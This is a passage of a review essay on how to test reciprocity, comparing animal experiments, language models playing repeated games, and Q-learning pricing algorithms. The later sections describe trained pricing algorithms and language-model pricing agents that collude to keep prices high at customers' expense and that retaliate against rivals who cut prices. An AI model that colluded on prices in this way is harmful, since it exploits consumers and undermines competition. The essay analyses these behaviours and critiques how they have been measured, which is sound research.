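The results changed when the partner's reward was a piece of walnut, which the parrots preferred to sunflower seeds. They then made the prosocial choice 61.5% of the time with turn-taking and 55.0% in the yoked control, a difference in the direction expected from reciprocity. But neither figure was reliably above chance, and the birds seem to have had trouble understanding the task. When tested alone, they chose the prosocial token less often when they could walk into the other compartment and collect the second seed than when they couldn't. The chooser also got one seed whichever token it picked, so it had no incentive to cheat. The study is therefore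 more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of whether parrots reciprocate.

In an earlier experiment by Malini Suchak and Frans de Waal, as Krasheninnikova and colleagues describe it, capuchin monkeys also made more prosocial choices when they took turns, and fewer in the yoked control. But a capuchin's choice didn't depend on its partner's choice in the previous trial. The capuchins weren't repaying individual choices, though it seems to have mattered to them that their partner was taking part. They passed the yoked control and failed the test of sequence, while the parrots did the reverse, so neither test can replace the other.

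Ballesta, Reymond and Duhamel (2019), in *Short-Term Reciprocity in Macaque's Social Decision-Making*, found a clearer response to a partner's choice. Pairs of long-tailed macaques took turns making decisions that delivered either juice or an unpleasant puff of air. The monkeys reciprocated the air puffs but not the juice, and only when they had seen their partner make the decision. The same outcome without a partner's decision did not have this effect, so the retaliation was not simply a reaction to the puff of air. The experiment leaves open whether macaques would repay a favour in the same way.

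### Chimpanzees with a past

Chimpanzees are a harder case because the animals in a laboratory have usually known each other for years. In 2009 Sarah Brosnan and colleagues gave pairs of chimpanzees a device that could deliver food either to both animals or only to the one that operated it, to test whether a chimpanzee would feed its partner more after the partner had fed it. Only one of the 11 pairs showed this positive reciprocity. Carter adds that Alicia Melis and colleagues had found no clear contingency in two other experiments, including the one in which a particular chimpanzee always pulled for the same partner.

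Carter thinks that existing bonds may have interfered with these tests. If a chimpanzee's attitude to a companion reflects a thousand past favours of equal weight, ten refusals in a laboratory would change the total by only about 1%, which is too little for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. Carter recommends that experimenters either use animals that don't know each other or account for their history. This is reasonable advice, but the possible interference makes the negative results hard to interpret. They are evidence against the idea that chimpanzees keep a running score of recent favours, but they provide little evidence about whether chimpanzees form attachments slowly.

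Martin Schmelz and colleagues got a more positive result in a different experiment, which *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* describes. One chimpanzee could take a safe option that guaranteed it food, or a risky one that let a second chimpanzee decide. The second could then feed only itself or feed both of them. It was more likely to feed both if the first chimpanzee seemed to have taken a risk for it. The researchers controlled what the first chimpanzee did by rigging the set-up so that the choice only appeared risky.

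In follow-up studies, chimpanzees did not give food to others that they had only seen helping a third party. They therefore seem to have been rewarding favours done for them, rather than generosity in general.

With AI agents, an experimenter can start a fresh copy of a language model that has never met its partner, so no earlier bond can outweigh a few rounds of defection. This advantage disappears if the agent keeps a memory between tasks, as some now do. The experimenter would then have to start from a copy of the agent's memory made before it met the partner, or account for everything the two had already done together.

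### What help from strangers does to rats

An agent may become more helpful after receiving help, even if its current partner wasn't the one who helped. Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, trained female rats to pull a stick that produced food for another rat. Rats that had recently received help from others pulled more often for a partner they had never met than rats that had received none.

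If an experiment uses only one partner and a rat helps more after that partner has helped it, some of the increase might have followed help from any rat. In a 2008 experiment that Carter describes, Rutte and Taborsky measured the two effects separately. Anonymous help increased pulling by 20%, and help from the same partner increased it by a further 51%. A rat that would otherwise pull ten times would pull 12 times after help from strangers and 17 or 18 times after help from the same partner, depending on whether the 51% applies to the original ten pulls or to the 12. About a quarter of the total increase would then not depend on who the partner was.

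In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021) made the task harder by having each rat meet four partners on four consecutive days. Some partners helped the rat and others didn't. On the fifth day, the rat met one of the four again and could give it food. The rats closely matched the amount of help that this partner had given. A rat that responded only to the total help it had received would have treated all four partners alike, so these rats must have kept some record of individual partners.

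Schweinfurth and Call list several other explanations that researchers have tested in rats. A rat that has just received food may be less hungry or more active than one that hasn't, and a rat that has watched its partner pull may copy it. Researchers have controlled for food intake, activity and copying, and none of them has explained the results. The experiments also always include a partner that didn't help, so that the researchers can compare how the same rat treats helpful and unhelpful partners.

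Critics have objected that the task is artificial and needs a lot of training. But *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports that rats also reciprocate grooming, without being taught, and that they take into account the quality of the help and how eager the partner was to give it. Males of wild descent reciprocate with known partners but, unlike females, don't pass help on to strangers, so the two rules can exist separately even within one species.

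### Scripted opponents for language models

Experimenters can control a language model's partner much more easily than a rat's, by writing a short program to play the other side. In an early example from 2024, Nicolò Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and others most of the time. The models, which are now old, tended to cooperate only when the opponent seldom defected.

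An agent that repeats its own last move can look like a strong reciprocator when it plays against tit-for-tat. Against an opponent that moves at random, the same agent would cooperate equally often after the opponent cooperates and after it defects. If an agent's two rates consistently differ in this test, it must therefore be responding to the opponent's moves.

Retaliating against an opponent that plays at random is pointless, because nothing the agent does will affect the opponent's next move. An agent that reciprocates only to influence its partner might notice this and defect throughout. It would then look unresponsive, even though it would reciprocate with a partner it could influence.

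In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) used scripted opponents that do respond. Five small open models played 30-round games against "generous" and "extortionate" programs, which cooperate with a probability that depends on what the two players did in the previous round. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that, with the right probabilities, such a program can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortionate program is set up to get the larger share of any gain from cooperation, and a generous one to get the smaller share.

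A standard example of extortion, with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), works like this:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the program cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the agent defected | 1/2 |
| Only the program defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the agent always cooperates, and let *x* be the long-run share of rounds in which the program cooperates. The program cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation and 7/26 after a round in which it alone defected, so *x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 7/11. The agent averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91 points per round, and the program averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or 3.73. Mutual defection would give each of them 1 point per round. Compared with that, the program gains 2.73 points and the agent gains 0.91, exactly a third as much.

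Cooperation with an extortionate program is hard to interpret. The agent may be ignoring how its partner behaves, or it may accept being exploited because retaliating would lower its score. If it always defected, the program would soon do the same and the agent would average 1 point.

Jung and colleagues measured how much more often each model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. The difference was 53 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 33 points for a small DeepSeek model. Because the researchers chose each model's opponents, differences this large are good evidence that the opponent's behaviour affected the model's. They conclude that models trained to reason at length before answering adapt to their opponents, while models trained only to follow instructions tend towards "passive compliance". However, one of the three reasoning models, Olmo, showed a difference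 of only 2 points, so the contrast depends on the other two.

The two instruction-following models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, also comply less uniformly than that label suggests. Gemma was 14 points less likely to cooperate after its opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation, while Llama was 28 points more likely. Making the best of a bad deal might explain why a model keeps cooperating after exploitation, but it doesn't easily explain why Llama cooperated more.

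In another part of the study, the models played single rounds with strangers whose reputations the researchers had made up. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-reputation partners than with low-reputation ones, and the instruction-following models 37 points more often. None of these partners had done anything to the model. So in the longer games, a model that defects after its partner does may be reacting to evidence that the partner is uncooperative, as it would with a stranger, rather than to how the partner treated it.

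### Opponents that change strategy

Experimenters can produce a defection more dramatically by changing the opponent's strategy mid-game, much as economists test pricing algorithms by forcing one to cut its price. Singh did this with programs from a collection of 240 strategies. The best model cooperated in 81.4% of its moves against programs that kept the same strategy throughout, and in 66.8% after a switch. The experimenter chose when the switch happened, so the agent's own behaviour can't have provoked it.

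When a cooperative opponent turned into a defector, the models' cooperation fell at once by about 20% and then slowly recovered. A tit-for-tat player would have stopped cooperating after one round and not started again until its opponent did. An agent that drifts back towards cooperation with a constant defector is not reciprocating very strictly, though Singh describes the recovery as a return to a balanced response.

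Singh also compared the models with ten people. In the results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt to a switch and the people took 5.4. Elsewhere, Singh writes both that the models adapted faster than people and that they adapted more slowly. Singh also writes that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, but the table lists their cooperation at 62.3%, below the model's. With only ten people and these contradictions, the comparison can't support a conclusion either way, so the useful finding is the drop in the models' cooperation.

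It is a response to defection, but we can't tell whether the models held the defection against that one opponent. An experimenter could find out by announcing a new opponent after several rounds of defection. If the agent judges each partner on its own conduct, it should treat the newcomer as it treated the first opponent before any defection. If it has become less cooperative in general, as rats become more helpful in general after strangers help them, it should cooperate less with the newcomer too.

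### Fixed and changing partners

Gao and Raffo came closest to testing whether the partner's identity matters, by comparing a fixed partner with changing ones. People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed. None of the five models reproduced this drop. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Qwen's stayed at 100%. Llama cooperated more when told its partners would change, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28% to 50%.

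This doesn't establish that the partner's identity had no effect on how the models played, because the changing condition also removed the history of play and the opponent's memory. Each model played only one game of a hundred rounds per condition, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

Another problem is that Phi's opponent was much more cooperative in the changing condition than in the fixed one, which nobody had planned. This can be calculated from the scores. In this version of the game, a player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A player's total therefore equals its own number of defections plus three times its opponent's number of cooperations. With the fixed opponent, Phi defected 72 times and scored 177, so its opponent must have cooperated 35 times. In the changing condition,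 Phi defected 50 times and scored 248, so its opponent must have cooperated 66 times.

Phi may have cooperated less with the fixed opponent than with strangers simply because its prompt was filling up with defections. If so, Phi could have been retaliating, even though this is the result that looks least like reciprocity. A scripted opponent that made the same moves in both conditions would have prevented this ambiguity.

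Krama's thesis contains a rough counterpart in birds. Early in the breeding season, chaffinches living among resident birds mobbed a stuffed owl, while those living among newly arrived migrants mobbed it little. The chaffinches among migrants mobbed more as the season went on and their neighbourhood settled. We would expect this if chaffinches take risks mainly for neighbours they will meet again. But resident and migratory neighbours may differ in other ways, so this comparison may also have changed more than the expected length of the relationship.

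### Controls that the language-model experiments lack

The flycatchers seemed ready to excuse an absent neighbour, and GPT-4 has done something partly comparable. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, researchers looked for conditions in which the model would forgive a partner's defection. GPT-4 began to cooperate again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. People react to this information in a similar way.

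This isn't enough to conclude that GPT-4 distinguishes a deliberate defection from an accident, because the prompt described other players in general and didn't identify any particular defection as a mistake. A remark about mistakes may also serve as a hint that the experimenter wants some forgiveness. To match the flycatcher experiment, one group of prompts would have to say that the partner chose to defect in round six, and another that a fault had entered the wrong move in that round.

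The following table gives the responses that each kind of experiment on language models can isolate.

| Experiment | Response to defection | Response to this partner in particular | Response to this partner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random opponents | Yes | No, the model has only one partner | No |
| Generous and extortionate opponents | Yes, for the opponent's whole pattern of play | No | No |
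| Opponents that change strategy | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed and changing opponents | No, the opponents' moves also differed | Not cleanly, because history and memory changed too | No |
| Telling the model that players make mistakes | No | No | Partly |

Gao and Raffo, Singh, and Jung and colleagues did not use a yoked control. They also did not compare a partner that refused to cooperate with one that was unable to, or measure how much of a model's response would have occurred if a stranger had treated it the same way. The last two comparisons make the flycatcher and rat experiments persuasive.

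A yoked control would be easy to run on a language model. An experimenter could take the record of a real game, stop it just after the partner defects, and show it to two fresh copies of the model. One copy would read that the partner chose its moves. The other would read that a random-number generator had fixed the partner's moves in advance, although the partner still received its points. Both would then choose their next move. Using fresh copies would avoid a problem with the parrot experiment, in which the birds always did the yoked session after the real one and could carry over habits from it.

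The prompt would need careful wording, because telling the agent that its partner had no choice could easily remove the prospect of repayment too. If the generator has fixed all the partner's moves, including future ones, the agent gains nothing by cooperating, and a purely selfish agent would defect for that reason alone. The parrots' yoked control had the same flaw, since a partner that couldn't choose also couldn't repay. The prompt should therefore say that the generator made the partner's moves so far and that the partner will choose its own from the next round on. Both copies would then have the same prospect of repayment. If the copy whose partner had no choice still cooperated more, the model would be making the same kind of allowance that the flycatchers seem to make for an absent neighbour.

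## Audits of trained pricing algorithms

Experimenters need such controls because they can't read a language model's strategy directly, as they can with some simpler AI agents. Economists have trained small pricing algorithms that store their whole strategy in a table, with an entry for every situation they can meet. A researcher can freeze the strategy by switching off the learning, then look up how the algorithm would react to any move by a competitor. Even so, economists still disagree about whether these algorithms reciprocate when they cooperate through collusion, in which two sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

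### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

The best-known experiment appears in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020). Two algorithms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every round, each picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 without knowing what the other will pick. Both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, if each maximised only its own profit for that round, and about 1.93, the monopoly price, if they maximised their joint profit. As in a prisoner's dilemma, a seller gains in the short run by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both undercut.

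The algorithms use Q-learning. Each keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 (15 × 15) pairs of prices the two sellers could have charged in the last round, and a column for each price it could charge next. Each entry estimates the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with profit in each later round worth 5% less than in the round before. After each round, the algorithm adds the profit it just made to 95% of the highest entry in the row for the prices just charged. It then moves the entry it used 15% of the way towards that sum.

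Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78, which earns each of them 0.32 per round, and one cuts its price to 1.62, which earns it 0.35. If the entry for this cut was 6.40 and the best entry in the new row is 6.20, the sum is 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.20, or 6.24, and the entry falls to 6.38. The cut earned the seller more than usual in that round, but its entry fell because the estimate of later earnings was too low to make up the difference.

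At first the algorithms chose prices at random, and they did so less often as training went on. Calvano and colleagues stopped each run once neither algorithm's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took about 400,000 rounds or more, equivalent to over 11 years if the sellers changed prices every 15 minutes. The algorithms had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. Yet across 1,000 runs, they earned on average 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring compared with competition.

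Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm, for a single round, to charge whatever price would earn it the most in that round. In the next round, the rival algorithm cut its price too. Both prices then returned to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperation, which would be partner control.

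### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists generally don't treat high prices alone as proof of collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion genuine if the algorithms keep their prices high because a rival would retaliate against a cut, and spurious if they have just failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. Spurious collusion is therefore a kind of incidental cooperation.

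One way to tell reciprocity from incidental cooperation is to make retaliation impossible or irrelevant. An algorithm without memory can't react to what its rival did last round, and one that optimizes only for the current round's profit can't be deterred by what its rival might do in the next. If prices stay high under either condition, the collusion must be spurious. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices under both.

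Calvano and colleagues traced that result to how the algorithms explored. Asker and colleagues had initially filled the tables with unrealistically high values, so every price an algorithm tried earned less than estimated, and it switched to another. It stopped switching once its estimates matched its profits, which could happen before it had learned to undercut. In a market where identical products cost 1 to make and sold for at most 2, memoryless algorithms trained this way settled well above cost. Those that explored at random nearly always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

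Impatience also lowered prices when exploration was random. In the original market, the algorithms' extra profit fell from over 80% of the possible gain to 16% as the weight on the next round's profit dropped from 0.95 to 0.35. Repeated-game theory predicts roughly this, since a threat of retaliation works only on a player that cares enough about later rounds. (The extra profit rose a little as the weight fell further, probably because the weight also affects how fast the algorithms learn.)

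This is good evidence that the high prices in the 2020 experiment depended on memory and patience. But memory and patience make other things possible besides retaliation, so it is not good evidence of retaliation.

### Other ways to produce the same pattern

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that pricing algorithms can appear to punish price cuts without responding to each other. Courthoud trained algorithms that could remember their own last price but never saw their rival's, in a market with five prices and closer competition. Their prices still ended up nearer the monopoly level than the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one algorithm to cut its price, the rival carried on as before because it could not see the cut. The algorithm that had made the cut then lowered its price further before returning to the old one, and lost money overall without any retaliation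 from the rival.

An algorithm can learn this habit because it rarely explores two rounds in a row late in training. After it tries a price cut, it follows its table in the next round and charges a very low price. This makes the cut seem unprofitable, although it would have been profitable if the algorithm had followed it with a better price. So patient algorithms with a memory can keep prices high without responding to each other, and a cut can lose money even if the rival doesn't react. In the 2020 experiment the rival's price did fall, so self-punishment can't be the whole explanation there.

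It is less clear what the rival was reacting to. Epivent and Lambin found that forced price rises set off the same price wars as forced cuts. This is odd if the aim of the price wars is to protect high prices, because a seller benefits when its competitor raises its price.

The size of the forced cut also made little difference in the 2020 results. When the algorithms had settled on 1.78, the rival's next price was about 13% lower on average, or 1.55, whether the cut was large or small. When they had settled on 1.70 or 1.93, it still fell to about 1.55. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that the most profitable price against a rival that chooses at random is 1.58. For much of their training, the algorithms faced a rival that often did choose at random. They may therefore have learned to charge a sensible price whenever something unusual happens, which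 an observer would see as punishment. Their response would still be contingent on the rival's behavior, but it would barely distinguish one unusual event from another.

Den Boer and colleagues also constructed an example in which the whole pattern appears although the two strategies are not in equilibrium, so at least one seller could do better by changing its strategy. Their market has two prices, high and low. Each firm charges the low price only after a round in which firm 1 alone did. Both start high, and an experimenter forces firm 1 to cut its price in round 1.

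| Round | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 1's profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 1 | Low (forced) | High | 0.368 | 0.338 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 0.223 | 0.338 |
| 3 | High | High | 0.338 | 0.338 |

Firm 1 gains 0.030 in round 1 and loses 0.115 in round 2, so its price cut is unprofitable. An experimenter would see a cut, a retaliation and a recovery. But firm 2 keeps its own price high even though firm 1 would never react to a cut. Firm 2 would earn 0.368 per round instead of 0.338, or 9% more, if it charged the low price in every round.

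The example does less damage to the idea of reciprocity than to that of equilibrium, because firm 2 does retaliate against firm 1. An experimenter who forced only firm 1 to cut its price would see firm 2 respond, but would be wrong to assume that firm 1 also responds to cuts by firm 2.

Den Boer and colleagues then trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms in the two-price market. In 41% of the pairs, both algorithms learned win-stay-lose-shift, and in 2.4% both learned grim trigger. Both strategies punish undercutting. Another 3.6% always charged the low price, and about 53% ended with strategies that weren't in equilibrium. Yet by the end of training, both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices must have come from pairs in which at least one algorithm could have earned more by changing its strategy.

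### The audit of 1,024 frozen pairs

With two prices there are only 256 possible pairs of strategies, so a researcher can check them all. With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits, which is far too many to check. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, instead ran several different tests on the same trained algorithms. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the 15-price market for two million rounds each and then froze them.

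The collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.669, or a price of about 1.78. The original pattern also reappeared when one algorithm was forced to cut its price. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices returned to their usual level or cycle in 1,006, after an average of 4.7 rounds. The response to a cut is therefore well established, at least between algorithms that trained together.

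Next, they forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival's price fell in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and then recovered. This confirmed Epivent and Lambin's finding and means the response doesn't distinguish a competitor that undercuts from one that raises its price.

The recovery was even less informative. A frozen pair always responds the same way to the same two prices, and there are only 225 possible combinations, so the prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced every combination and found that in 914 of the pairs, all 225 led to the same final prices or cycle. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same result in 92% of their runs and taken it as evidence that the algorithms reliably resume cooperation.

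To test how much of the recovery depended on learning, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers. These random pairs returned to their earlier prices after a forced change in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for the trained pairs. The random pairs took 14 rounds on average, and the trained pairs took five. Training made recovery faster and more reliable, but seeing a single pair recover would be weak evidence that it had learned to, since a random pair would probably have recovered too.

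Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the algorithms' return to cooperation from every starting point as the pivotal test, and conclude that they have no punishment mechanism. That conclusion is too strong, because two win-stay-lose-shift players also return to cooperation from every starting point, and their strategy punishes defectors. The test shows only that the recovery can't be used as evidence of punishment.

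The trained algorithms' tables had room for a proper punishment strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such strategies into tables of the same size. One charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was too low, and stopped punishing as soon as the rival stopped undercutting. The other never stopped punishing once it had started. Its memory covered only one round, so it treated its own low price in that round as a sign that it was already punishing. Both strategies worked as intended, but the trained algorithms' tables looked nothing like a clear rule of this kind.

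The algorithms also did badly against an opponent that did punish. It started at a cooperative price and switched permanently to the competitive price once the algorithm undercut it. Of the 2,048 algorithms, 1,577 undercut it within four rounds. This is good evidence that they couldn't recognise a partner worth cooperating with, but weaker evidence that they don't retaliate. A frozen algorithm can't learn that a new opponent is unforgiving. It also may never have settled on this opponent's opening price, in which case that price would have been just another unusual situation for it.

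Another of the tests seems to me harder to count against punishment.

The audit compared each algorithm's pricing response to its rival's last price with the response that would maximise its profit in the current round. The match was weak, with an average correlation of 0.18. But a strict punisher would also match poorly, because it charges the competitive price after every rival price except the agreed one.

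### Frozen agents with strangers

An algorithm that has learned a strategy such as tit-for-tat should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by pairing frozen algorithms from different training runs. Across 2,000 pairings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a fall in the average price from about 1.78 to 1.53. In 7.4% of pairings, prices fell below the competitive level.

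The index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the two algorithms came from different pairs that had settled on the same price. Mismatched prices therefore don't explain the drop. Algorithms from different runs had often settled on different prices, and each might have treated the other's usual price as a violation, but that would be a failure to agree on a price rather than a lack of reciprocity. These averages cover all 225 possible starting points. Two algorithms with the same usual price would presumably hold it if they started there, but they usually couldn't return to it from other starting points, because each had learned a way back that worked only with its old partner.

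Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse when they paired algorithms that had not trained together and left learning on. The extra profit fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then rose again as the algorithms adapted. Relearning took less than a tenth as long as the original training, but still took tens of thousands of rounds. The frozen test is better for finding out how an algorithm acts with a new partner before it adapts, and the learning test is better for predicting what will happen if the two keep interacting.

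If cooperation collapses when the algorithms are matched with new partners, it depended on the original pairing, so neither algorithm can safely be called cooperative or reciprocal on its own. The original partners may still have been responding to each other in ways that worked only between them. Cooperation can also survive a change of partner without being reciprocal. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso mention a study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion survived such a change once each algorithm could see only its own last price. It survived because the algorithms weren't responding to their partners' prices.

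### Whether undercutting pays

Retaliation deters undercutting only if it makes undercutting unprofitable. The single forced cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 afterwards.

A seller may earn more by changing its whole strategy than by cutting its price once and then returning to its old strategy. Because the rival's table was frozen, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the most profitable price in each of the 225 situations, taking into account all of the rival's later responses. The best plan earned 17.5% more on average than the algorithm's own strategy. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already earning as much as possible against their rival, and only one pair consisted of two such algorithms.

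This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who wrote that their trained algorithms couldn't be exploited "no matter how smart the opponent is". They found that in about half of their runs both algorithms played a best response at their usual prices, and that on average the algorithms gave up only 0.2% of their profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check changed one price at a time and assumed the algorithm would follow its old table afterwards. A seller that does this has to go through the price war, but one that plans ahead can cut its price and then choose whichever prices lead through the most profitable parts of its rival's table.

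The audit also trained most of its algorithms for a fixed number of rounds, while Calvano and colleagues waited until the strategies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but Courthoud had reached the same conclusion by freezing one algorithm and retraining the other against it. The retrained algorithm found a more profitable strategy. When the frozen algorithm always charged the competitive price, retraining found nothing better, as expected.

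Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither algorithm ever tries the plans that would earn more. The algorithms hardly explore once they have settled on a high price. This explains the results well, but retaliation may still have some effect. It makes the most obvious kind of undercutting unprofitable, which may matter to a learner that tries one change at a time.

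### What the defenders can answer

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues replied to the point about price rises. They argued that punishing a rise is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger, the standard theoretical example, also punishes any departure from the agreed price. This is a fair answer, since a crude rule can still deter undercutting. But they admitted they were puzzled that algorithms would learn this by trial and error, and their answer doesn't address the 17.5%.

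In the original paper, Calvano and colleagues also pointed out that after a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before recovering. They argued that a system simply returning to rest would not first move further away. This rules out a mechanism like a spring, but the algorithms set prices from a table, which can lead from any prices to any others. In the run that Calvano and colleagues mapped in detail, prices fell first and then climbed back from almost every starting point, so a further fall after a small cut would be expected whether or not it is a punishment. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) still treats a map of this kind as evidence that the algorithms have learned to reward and punish.

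Some algorithms learn a proper punishment strategy. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning algorithm that charged the monopoly price as long as both sellers had done so in the last round, punished a deviation with one round at the competitive price, and then returned to the monopoly price. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which Q-learning produces grim trigger. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that some of 1,000 trained Q-learning policies kept colluding even with an opponent that best-responded to them. Even when the average gain is 17.5%, there may therefore be a few algorithms that nobody could profitably undercut.

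More advanced algorithms may also do better. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the rival retaliated in every run in which the tested price cut was unprofitable. It also retaliated in about 20% of the runs in which the cut was profitable, but too weakly to deter it. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a rival retaliates and whether the retaliation is strong enough to deter the cut.

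Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried to suppress algorithms' responses to their rivals' moves. They measured how differently an algorithm chooses its prices after its rival has cooperated and after it has defected. With only two possible moves, this is the difference between the two cooperation rates. They then reduced the algorithm's reward in proportion to this difference. Collusion fell substantially in two kinds of simulated market, as we would expect if the responses were keeping prices high. However, the method also pushes the algorithms towards the competitive outcome in another way, so the penalty may not explain the whole reduction. Sivachandran and Paleja also assume, based on the 2020 results, that a punishment strategy exists.

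The table below sets out how far each test can take a researcher.

| Test | A positive result supports | It doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Force a price cut and watch the rival | The rival responds to a change | Whether it responds to undercutting in particular |
| Force a price rise as well | If only cuts provoke the rival, it responds to undercutting | Whether the response makes undercutting unprofitable |
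| Compare the recovery with random tables | Training made the recovery faster or more reliable | Whether the response is a punishment |
| Write a punishment rule into the same table | The agent could have learned such a rule | Whether it did |
| Pair frozen agents with strangers | Each agent has a strategy that works with new partners | Whether that strategy responds to the partner |
| Calculate the best plan against a frozen rival | If no plan beats cooperating, the rival's responses deter undercutting | Whether the rival would deter others as well |

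The last test can establish deterrence because undercutting always raises a seller's profit in the round when it happens. If it doesn't raise long-run profit, even for a seller that chooses all its later prices well, the rival's response must be the reason. The test would also expose self-punishment, because the best plan against a rival that doesn't react to price cuts is to keep undercutting it.

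### From lookup tables to language models

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, found little evidence that businesses commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The results about lookup tables may therefore have little bearing on real markets, but some of the tests work on any agent. An experimenter can force a language model's price up or down, give the model a scripted opponent, or pair it with a model it has never played.

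*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) adapts the forced cut to language models. It copies the market and both agents mid-game, forces one firm to lower its price in the copy, and lets the copies continue for up to six rounds. Unlike the 2020 experiment, it also compares the other firm's response with that of a seller that ignores the future. Such a seller will usually lower its price a little when a competitor does, because the lower price is now the most profitable one. In these markets, it would follow a 10-cent cut with one of about 3 to 4 cents. A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that and makes the forced cut unprofitable. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed its competitor slightly both up and down, by no more than a seller that ignores the future would.

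The original Q-learning algorithms would probably pass the first part of this test. From a starting price of 1.78, the most profitable one-round cut was about 0.18, and the rival's price then fell by about 0.23. But the second part covers only two simple kinds of cut, so a language model could pass it and still be vulnerable to a cleverer plan, as the Q-learning algorithms were.

Calculating the best plan against a language model is much harder, because the model can respond to the whole history of the game and there is no complete table to inspect. Luo and colleagues partly got around this by allowing only four prices, which gives 16 possible combinations for the last round. They asked the model for its next price 16 times after each combination and treated the answers as the model's table. This is practical, but the table may become inaccurate after a few more rounds, because the prompt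 will contain a longer history. Retraining a separate algorithm against the model, as Courthoud did with Q-learning, would avoid assuming that the table stays fixed, but it would need many more rounds.

The argument about recovery doesn't apply to language models, because it depends on the algorithm having only 225 possible situations and always doing the same thing in each. A language model with a growing transcript is never in exactly the same situation twice, and its answers are partly random. If its prices recover after a disturbance, the size of the table can't be the reason, although the model might still be returning to a price it would have charged anyway.

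Language models also differ from Q-learning algorithms in that they can adapt to a stranger while frozen, because their input includes the play so far. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, most agents based on GPT-5 mini behaved like grim trigger, but one agent, whose prompt included a record of earlier play against tit-for-tat, restored cooperation with some opponents after a long period of competition. A stranger test on a language model therefore has to specify the agent's instructions and memories, since a different record might have led the agent to behave differently.

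Results from one model may not hold for the next, either. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Fish and colleagues reset language-model agents, changed the earlier prices and found behaviour that resembled retaliation. Luo and colleagues used similar prompts with newer models and found that GPT-5 mini mostly charged the competitive price when it had no record of earlier play. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that, even for a single model, pricing could change when the agents were plainly told to avoid collusion, an instruction that has no equivalent in a Q-learning table.

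## Experiments that change the incentives or the wording

An agent that cooperates in order to be repaid should cooperate less when nobody can repay it. An experimenter can test this by announcing the last round, playing only one round, or choosing payoffs that make a return worthless. The same agent shouldn't change its behaviour when the experimenter only rewords the description of the game. Both tests are easy to run on language models because the prompt contains the rules and payoffs. Animals have to learn the payoffs from the food they get, which can take days.

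### Blue jays

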